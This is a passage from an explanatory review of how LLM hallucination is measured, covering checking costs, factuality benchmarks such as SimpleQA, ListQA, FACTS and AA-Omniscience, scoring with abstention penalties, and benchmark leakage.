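Changing the definition of hallucination can shift the rate for a single set of answers by more than the whole range of rates in the review. In the study by Holderried and colleagues, the rate is 16.4% if every invention counts and 1.9% if only implausible answers do. GPT-3.5 would exceed the 5% limit only under the first definition. The rate also depends on the questions. If the students had asked only questions the script explicitly covered, about 1.2% of the answers would have contained inventions.

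The length of the conversation affects what a rate means for a student. If each answer has a probability p of containing a hallucination, and errors are independent, then the chance of at least one in n answers is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Rate per answer | Chance of at least one in 5 answers | Chance of at least one in 28 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 1.5% | 8% |
| 5% | 23% | 76% |

Students in the study by Holderried and colleagues typically asked about 28 questions. At the recommended limit of 5%, roughly three-quarters of such interviews would include at least one hallucination. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model invents, such as a smoking habit or an insulin dose, so it helps to publish the answers as well as the rate. Trewren and colleagues released their screenplays and a full list of the 79 inventions, so a reader who disagrees with their 0% can use the list to calculate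 a different figure.

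## What each method costs

Checking an answer against a script or a document usually takes more work than rating it. But the two methods spread their costs differently. An evaluator pays once to build a reference, then pays again for each answer checked against it. With ratings, the whole cost comes from judging answers. Let F be the cost of building the reference, c the cost of checking one answer and r the cost of rating one. Checking n answers then costs F + cn, rating them costs rn, and checking is cheaper once:

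n > F / (r − c)

If a check costs more than a rating, the reference never pays for itself. That was the usual situation when people did both jobs.

### What studies have paid people

| Study | Task | Pay per text and person |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Rate a short news summary | $0.25 |
| Hosking and colleagues | Rate the overall quality of an output | £0.15 |
| Hosking and colleagues | Mark several kinds of error in an output | £0.30 |
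| Min and colleagues | Check every claim in a biography | $4 |

The biographies contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the model, so Min's team paid about 10 to 15 cents per claim. Hosking's two prices are the fairest comparison because they are for the same kind of text. Marking errors cost twice as much as rating.

For long summaries, most of the work is reading the source. In a test by Krishna and colleagues, annotators took a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses of a summary and 41 seconds across all clauses. At the $15 to $20 an hour the team paid, a 41-second judgment costs about 17 to 23 cents. Judging only half the clauses nearly preserves the ranking of summaries, but it saves less than half the money because annotators still have to read the whole source.

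### How many ratings equal one check

Ratings are cheap per item but noisy. If raters' scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of s, the average of k scores has a standard error of s / √k. Matching the precision of one checker therefore takes (s for ratings / s for checks)² raters. In Krishna's study, the standard deviations for summaries of stories were 18.5 points for ratings and 6.8 for checks, so one checker was as precise as 7.4 raters. For the two sets of biomedical summaries, one checker was as precise as 2.6 and 1.6 raters. If a check costs twice as much as a rating, as in Hosking's study, then in two of these three cases checking is the cheaper way to score a single summary to a given precision.

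Ratings look better when the aim is a model's average score, because the answers themselves also vary in quality. With one judge per answer, the standard error of the average over n answers is:

standard error = √((a² + s²) / n)

Suppose the standard deviation of the answers' true scores, a, is 15 points and the evaluator wants a standard error of 2 points. Using the values of s for ordinary biomedical summaries, the evaluator needs 91 rated answers (s = 11.8) or 70 checked ones (s = 7.3). Ratings therefore cost less in total if a check costs more than 1.3 times as much as a rating.

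Small differences between models are expensive to detect with subjective ratings. If each rating has a random error of 1 point, a gap of 0.03 points, like the one between three of Tang's models, reaches twice its standard error only after about 8,900 ratings per model. At 25 cents per rating, those cost about $2,200 per model.

The errors that crowdworkers miss also raise the price of each error they find. Hosking's team paid £1.20 per output for four error annotations. For outputs with a normal tone, that comes to about £28 per output flagged for a factual error. It would have been about £6 if the crowdworkers had found errors as often as the researchers did.

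### Building a benchmark for less

*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) made benchmark building cheaper by getting many labels from each reading of a document. An annotator reads a document with a short summary and confirms that the summary is accurate. ChatGPT then writes many slightly edited versions of the summary, and the same annotator labels each one as consistent, inconsistent or borderline. In a summary about European Commission staff who had to delete TikTok from their work devices, changing "forced" to "instructed" kept the summary consistent, while changing it to "not required" did not.

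The SummEdits benchmark has 6,348 items from ten kinds of text, including Shakespeare scenes and sales calls. It took about 150 hours and $3,000 to build, or 47 cents per item. Each kind of text cost about $300. Laban and colleagues estimate that each would have cost $6,000 at the pace of an earlier benchmark, FRANK, whose annotators needed 30 minutes per sample.

The labels were also highly repeatable, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for all three labels and 0.92 after the researchers removed the borderline items. Part of that agreement comes from leaving out the hard cases, which a real evaluation can't do. Because the errors are artificial, SummEdits can test how well a judge finds errors but not how often a model makes them. Measuring a model's hallucination rate still requires paying to check its own summaries.

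Harder material takes much more expert time. Huang and colleagues' benchmark of research claims took over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim. A reference also needs upkeep. On the test set, the first round of labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time, and three rounds of audits to correct the labels took the rest. The audits took less time each round, as the number of claims that needed an expert fell from 621 in the first round to 182 in the last.

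### Claims about whole books

An electronic copy of a book costs little, but reading the book just to check a summary takes many hours. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested summaries of 26 works of fiction published in 2023 or 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. To avoid the extra reading time, they hired 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure.

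Annotators received $200 per book to check the claims in five summaries, which took about 11 hours. The total was $5,200 for 3,158 claims, or $40 per summary and $1.65 per claim. That is more than ten times Min's price per claim, even though it doesn't include payment for reading the book the first time. Half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed required indirect reasoning to refute. For example, to refute a claim that a character's father was pressuring him to join the family business, the annotator had to infer the opposite from the father's bribes to get him his dream job.

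In early 2024, models could not take over this work. The best automatic checker, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its prompt, had an F1 of only 0.58 for finding unfaithful claims. This method was also expensive, which limited the test to seven books. Models have improved greatly since then, so newer ones may do better.

### SAFE and its human competitors

For shorter answers, automatic checking already looked competitive in 2024. Wei and colleagues, who developed SAFE, compared its verdicts with Min's human labels for about 16,000 claims from biographies and found that they agreed on 72%. The researchers then settled a random sample of 100 disagreements themselves, with internet access, and sided with SAFE in 76. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the human annotators.

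The comparison was uneven. Min's annotators had to use Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could search the web, so some of the "human errors" probably came from true claims that Wikipedia didn't mention. SAFE's developers also judged who was right. The comparison is strong evidence that SAFE was cheaper, but weaker evidence that it was more accurate than people with the same sources.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a fairer test, in which three annotators with full internet access judged 786 claims from biographies and the majority verdict decided each one.

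| Method | Agreement with the majority | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, automatic version | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

BAFE, Zhao and colleagues' own method, first looks for each claim on a Wikipedia page and sends only the unsupported ones to Google, with one search per claim instead of SAFE's five. SAFE's extra searches did not produce better verdicts in this comparison. They often returned the same results, and the researchers suspect that irrelevant results misled the judge.

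These methods are slow because they involve many separate steps. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches, and about 100 seconds, to check a typical answer with 23 claims.

### Prices with current models

A check now costs less than a cent when the evidence is already at hand. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested how well GPT-6 Astra and Jev could decide whether documents supported 495 human-labeled claims. Jev is a small commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but writes no text. The paper also tested a combination that kept Jev's confident verdicts and sent the other claims to Astra.

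| Checker | Cost per 1,000 claims | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.05 | 73.3% | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $8.93 | 73.8% | 14.1% |
| Combination | $2.92 | 74.1% | 19.2% |

Jev would miss more hallucinations than Astra, although it looks like good value by balanced accuracy. It approved 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while Astra approved 28. The combination has the same weakness. Using confidence scores to choose which claims to send to Astra did not clearly help, since sending a similar share at random worked about as well for $2.81. The company that employs Do Rosario and Atef sells claim verification, although their results do not favor the cheap option.

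Looking for evidence costs more than judging it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) used agents to fact-check machine-written misinformation, and web searches made up about two-thirds of the cost. Articles from the cheapest models cost about 0.1 cents each to write and over 20 cents each to check.

The most thorough agents cost even more. DeepFact-Eval, Huang and colleagues' agent for scientific claims, cost $1.16 per claim when it ran on GPT-4.1, with 83.4% accuracy. Checking related claims in groups of five cut the cost to $0.30 per claim but lowered accuracy to 77.9%. Groups of ten cost $0.21 per claim, with 76.3% accuracy. That is still good value compared with GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that cost $0.18 per claim and was right 69.1% of the time. Checking a report with 300 claims using DeepFact-Eval would cost $348 one claim at a time and $63 in groups of ten.

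Ordinary software can check claims quickly if the evidence is structured data. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), a program checked a typical set of 14 claims in about 9 millionths of a second. A medical school could check what a simulated patient says about their age or daily dose in a similar way if the script stored those details as separate fields. It would first need a model to extract the claims from free conversation.

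Checking claims against long references remains expensive. Figures from Do Rosario and Atef imply that Astra costs $10 per million tokens of input. At that price, giving it a book of average length from the FABLES study each time it checks a claim would cost about $1.21 per claim, not far below the $1.65 for a human check. Reusing the stored text of the book between claims would lower the price.

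Reported model costs can also leave out human work. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a total of $51.82 for the whole study, including $10.06 for building the dataset. That total covers only payments to model providers, not the work of the people who audited the claims flagged by the automatic checker. They judged 235 of the 606 flags to be mistakes. Skipping the audit would not have changed the reported total, but it would have made the hallucination rate much too high.

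### A worked budget

Suppose a team wants to test chatbots on 100 questions and expects ten claims per answer. It pays for 15 hours of work to prepare reference documents that cover the questions. At Laban's rate of $20 an hour, the documents cost $300, the same as one kind of text cost in SummEdits.

Three crowd ratings per answer cost 75 cents at Tang's price. Having a person check the ten claims in an answer costs about $1.20, at 12 cents per claim. GPT-6 Astra costs 9 cents for the same ten checks, with another 2 cents budgeted for splitting the answer into claims.

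| Answers judged | Three crowd ratings each | Reference and human checker | Reference and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $75 | $420 | $311 |
| 1,000 | $750 | $1,500 | $410 |
| 10,000 | $7,500 | $12,300 | $1,400 |

With a human checker, using a reference never saves money. With Astra, it starts to save money after 300 / (0.75 − 0.11), or about 470 answers, which the team would reach while testing the fifth chatbot. If the team also pays a person to check 100 answers and compares the verdicts with Astra's, the fixed cost rises to $420 and the break-even point to about 660 answers. Specialists would raise it further, since a $3,000 reference needs about 4,700 answers to break even. For a simulated patient, the script already exists, so automatic checking is cheaper from the first answer.

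Rating becomes the cheaper method at any number of answers if a model does it. One call to Astra for each answer would cost about 1 cent if the prompt were as short as the ones above, compared with 11 cents for checking ten claims. The saving on 1,000 answers is only about $100, plus the cost of the reference. Since judges without evidence make many more mistakes, a team that already has a reference has little reason to choose rating for the saving.

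## What verifiable benchmarks measure and what they leave out

A verifiable benchmark is a fixed set of questions whose answers anyone can check against stated evidence. Every model answers the same questions, so models are easy to compare. The drawback is that the benchmark can only include questions whose answers can be checked this way.

### Questions with one stable answer

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in 2024. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024; not the Wei and colleagues who developed SAFE) explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that each question had to have a single answer that would not change. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" would not qualify, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right, but asking which city they met in would.

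The person who wrote a question also supplied a web page that supported the answer. A second person then answered the question without seeing the first answer. It stayed in the test only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites.

To estimate how many faulty questions remained, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer a random 1,000. An LLM grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. The researchers read all 56 and attributed 15 to mistakes by the grader and 13 to mistakes by the third person. The other 28 came from faults in the questions, so the team estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. One of these was about the year an exhibition showed John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition showed it in both 2014 and 2015. The estimate would miss any mistake that all three people made, for instance because they relied on the same web page.

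The questions also had to be hard, so writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the final set correctly, but this selection makes that figure a poor estimate of how often it was right in ordinary use.

### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. Many of the questions they removed were repetitive rather than wrong. For example, SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues suspect that the question writers' incentives led to the repetition.

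| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict use by AI companies | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models answered correctly | 1,000 |

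The check for ambiguity and conflicting sources removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, which is four times the error rate Wei and colleagues had estimated. The two figures are compatible because selecting hard questions also tends to select questions with faulty gold answers. In the earlier steps, Haas and colleagues favored questions that three leading models had all got wrong, and a question with a faulty gold answer is likely to be one of those.

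The revised benchmark also accepts a range for numerical answers. The original grader had failed a model for giving the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour as 103 km when the reference answer was 105 km. On the same 1,073 questions, the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4%. Removing the easiest 73 questions then lowered it to 55.6%. The model had not changed, so such a score depends partly on the benchmark designers' choices.

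Those choices can also favor some models over others. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find hard questions. GPT-4o and two newer Claude models scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower on the new test than on the old one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored slightly higher. The way the questions were selected may explain some of that difference.

### Lists and documents

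*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) extends this approach to answers with three to ten items. One of its 9,045 questions is about which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for a particular choreography award between 2010 and 2024, with Mars as both performer and choreographer. The date range keeps the answer from changing. All the answers come from Wikipedia tables.

A second person checked every question and answer. The team discarded 10% and made minor corrections to 51%. In a later audit of 481 questions, they found errors in eight, or 1.7% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 3.2%). The auditors compared each answer with its Wikipedia table, so this rate does not cover mistakes in the table or items missing from it.

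To score a list in ListQA, a program pairs each item with the most similar item in the gold answer, and an LLM judge decides whether each pair matches. Extra and missing items both lower the score. Without extended reasoning, the best model, GPT-5.4, had an F1 of 36.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.6% from memory and 84.7% with the relevant Wikipedia page in its prompt, so ListQA mostly measures what a model remembers. A model gets no credit for declining to answer.

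In Google's FACTS Grounding, a model writes a long answer based on a document, and LLM judges decide whether the document supports it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines a second version of this test with three others: short factual questions answered from memory, questions the model can research with a search tool, and questions about images. These are some of the percentages of accurate answers from late 2025.

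| Model | From a document | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

The leaderboard ranks models by their average over the four tests, which is 52.0 for o3 and 51.3 for Claude Opus 4.5. But Claude is much better when given a document, while o3 is much better from memory. For choosing a model to summarize contracts, the first column is a better guide than the average.

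### Scoring with abstention

A model that lacks the answer to a question can guess or decline, and benchmarks differ in how they score each response. Suppose a benchmark gives two models the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them, 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly. Model B answers 50 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines the other 40.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers as a share of all questions | 60% | 50% |
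| Right answers as a share of attempts | 60% | 83% |
| F-score (harmonic mean of the two shares) | 60% | 62.5% |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 20 | 40 |
| Right answers minus three times the wrong answers | −60 | 20 |

Model A does better only on the first score, which is the most common one. Anyone worried about hallucination would probably choose Model B, which gave a quarter as many wrong answers.

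SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified both use the F-score. With c right answers, a attempts and n questions, it simplifies to:

F = 2c / (a + n)

Answering one more question with a guess raises a model's expected F-score if the guess's chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative.

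Real models with nearly equal F-scores can also differ widely in how often they answer and how often they are wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.2%. Claude attempted only 35.5% of the questions, while Gemini attempted 96.9%. Claude answered 16.3% of all the questions incorrectly, and Gemini answered 69.1% incorrectly.

### A penalty for wrong answers

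In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that right-or-wrong scoring helps hallucination persist. Under such scoring, "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earn nothing, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give some. If developers tune their models to do well on these tests, the models learn to guess. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

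Adding more hallucination benchmarks will not help much, in their view, while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They would instead add a confidence threshold t to the instructions of the existing tests. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs:

penalty = t / (1 − t)

For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is:

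p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.) At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and at 70% it is −0.2.

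If the two models did equally well on the 60 questions that both attempted, Model A got 10 right and 30 wrong on the 40 that Model B declined, a success rate of 25%. By the same formula, Model A is then the better choice only if the threshold is below 25%, which means a penalty of less than a third of a point for each wrong answer. A penalty that small might be reasonable for a pub quiz, but not for questions about drug doses.

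The reasoning about test strategy is sound, but the claim that scoring explains why models still hallucinate is less certain, because it rests on an argument about incentives rather than an experiment. Claude Opus 4 declined nearly two-thirds of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, so developers can evidently train a model to abstain even when most benchmarks give no credit for it. Kalai and colleagues also accept that any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but stating it in the question at least lets a model adapt to it.

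### AA-Omniscience

The testing firm Artificial Analysis built a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law and health. Artificial Analysis used a language-model agent to write the questions from academic and industry sources. The main score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. When the benchmark appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

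Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) also includes a hallucination rate with an unusual definition:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model answers incorrectly when it fails to answer correctly, not the share of its answers that are wrong. Model A's rate is 40 / 40, or 100%, and Model B's is 10 / 50, or 20%.

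In the autumn 2026 results, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest main score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of right answers (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%). Missing figures for two of these models, marked "about", are calculated on the assumption that the main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

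| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |

The two models resemble Models B and A. A reader who saw only a hallucination rate of 69% might conclude that most of Claude's answers were false, when about 22% were. The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%.

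### Fact-checkers as judges

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a different kind of benchmark in 2026. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a plan for staff to ask leading models the same questions every day and judge the answers on five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

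The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks and 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact wrote benchmark answers and labelled the chatbots' responses by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claims linked to the more sensitive questions.

The faults they did find would be hard to catch with a test like SimpleQA. Some chatbots presented old policies or figures as current. Several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. Such an answer may be true of England but fail to mention that the rule doesn't apply throughout the UK.

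With 22 questions, though, the benchmark is too small to rank models precisely. If a chatbot answered 20 of them well, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar questions would run from about 72% to 97%. Repeating the questions every day shows whether the answers are consistent but doesn't add subjects. The method also combines claim checking with ratings. Two people can settle whether a figure is out of date by looking it up, but they may well disagree about whether an answer on asylum support is balanced.

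### Leaked questions

Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. This raises the model's score without improving its accuracy on other questions. Learning the same facts from Wikipedia is different, because some benchmarks are meant to test that kind of learning. The memory test in FACTS, for instance, uses only answers that appear in Wikipedia, because Wikipedia is probably in every model's training data.

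Benchmarks usually guard against leaks by keeping some questions private. Cheng and colleagues publish half of the 2,104 questions in their memory test and withhold the rest. Comparing scores on the two halves can reveal leaks, because a model that had trained on the public questions should do better on them. Artificial Analysis made this comparison for 86 models when it launched version 1.1 in October 2026. Scores on public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and public scores averaged 0.2 points lower.

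That is good evidence that leaks had not distorted the ranking at launch. It doesn't rule out a leak that affected one or two models, and the public questions have had more time to spread since then. The result also isn't evidence about SimpleQA or ListQA, whose developers released all their questions and answers.

### Answers that go out of date

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran cite research showing that 24% to 64% of the time-sensitive questions in popular datasets had outdated gold answers. A model with current knowledge would lose points on these questions. Lists are more likely to become outdated than single answers. If each item has a 1% chance of going out of date, independently of the others, a list of ten has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ chance, or 9.6%, of containing at least one outdated item.

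Specifying the time period in the question solves this problem, but a question about 2010 to 2024 can't show whether a chatbot knows today's rules. Outdated answers were one of the main weaknesses described in Full Fact's report. Testing for them requires questions whose answers change, and someone has to keep the reference current. Another option is to write new questions from the news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots that used this method.

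Benchmarks also become outdated as models improve. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience, which lowered most models' scores.

### Easy to check, easy to miss

A test with one indisputable answer per question favours certain kinds of fact. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, 76% of that benchmark's answers are dates, people, numbers or places. ListQA is only in English, and 78% of its questions centre on the United States. *HalluScore* uses 827 Arabic questions, partly because most hallucination benchmarks are in English or Chinese.

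The best defense of these benchmarks is that a narrow test can still be useful if nobody mistakes it for a general one. Wei and colleagues present SimpleQA as a measure of one dimension of factuality. New benchmarks can cover neglected languages and subjects, as *HalluScore* does, but they can't easily cover advice or forecasts.

Short-answer tests also leave most of what a chatbot writes unchecked. The grader for SimpleQA Verified scores only the direct answer and disregards any further statements that don't contradict the gold answer. A model could correctly name the drummer who owns a taco restaurant, invent three details about his career, and still get full marks.

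Omissions are harder to measure, though ListQA shows that a benchmark can do it when the complete answer is a known list. For each question in the FACTS image test, people listed the essential facts that a good response should include, along with other relevant facts. A response passes only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing on the list, in the image or in common knowledge. One model's description of a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it gave the colour of the artist's name as white instead of black.

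Scoring the two requirements separately shows that the models have different weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its responses and avoided contradictions in 58.8%, while the figures for GPT-5 were 59.9% and 64.7%. But the automatic judge's estimates of how many essential facts a response included agreed only moderately with human judgements, with a rank correlation of 0.64.

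Checking a summary against a list of essential facts still can't measure emphasis. A drug-trial summary that gives the deaths only half a sentence would pass because it mentions them.

### From short answers to long ones

When Wei and colleagues released SimpleQA, they said it was an open question whether models that do well on short answers also write accurate long ones. The evidence since then is mostly indirect.

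Error rates on SimpleQA clearly don't carry over to long answers. GPT-4o answered 60.8% of SimpleQA's questions wrongly. When OpenAI measured hallucination in long answers from GPT-4o and six other models, without web browsing, on three sets of prompts, the rates ranged from 0.8% to 37.7%. The lower rates are not surprising, because SimpleQA's questions are deliberately obscure, and a model that writes a long answer can largely choose which facts to mention.

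Models might still rank in a similar order on short and long answers, and the FACTS results allow a rough test of this. The published scores for 15 models give a correlation of about 0.33 between short answers from memory and long answers from a document. With so few models, a correlation that weak could be due to chance. The tests also differ in both the length of the answer and the source of the information, so the correlation doesn't separate the two effects. It would be low if remembering facts and keeping to a document were separate skills.

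Researchers could test whether short-answer accuracy predicts long-answer accuracy by having a model write biographies, turning each claim into a short question, and comparing the errors in the two formats on the same facts. Without such a test, a good SimpleQA score is weak evidence that a model's reports or summaries are accurate. A team that needs long answers should test those directly, with a benchmark such as HalluHard or with its own documents.
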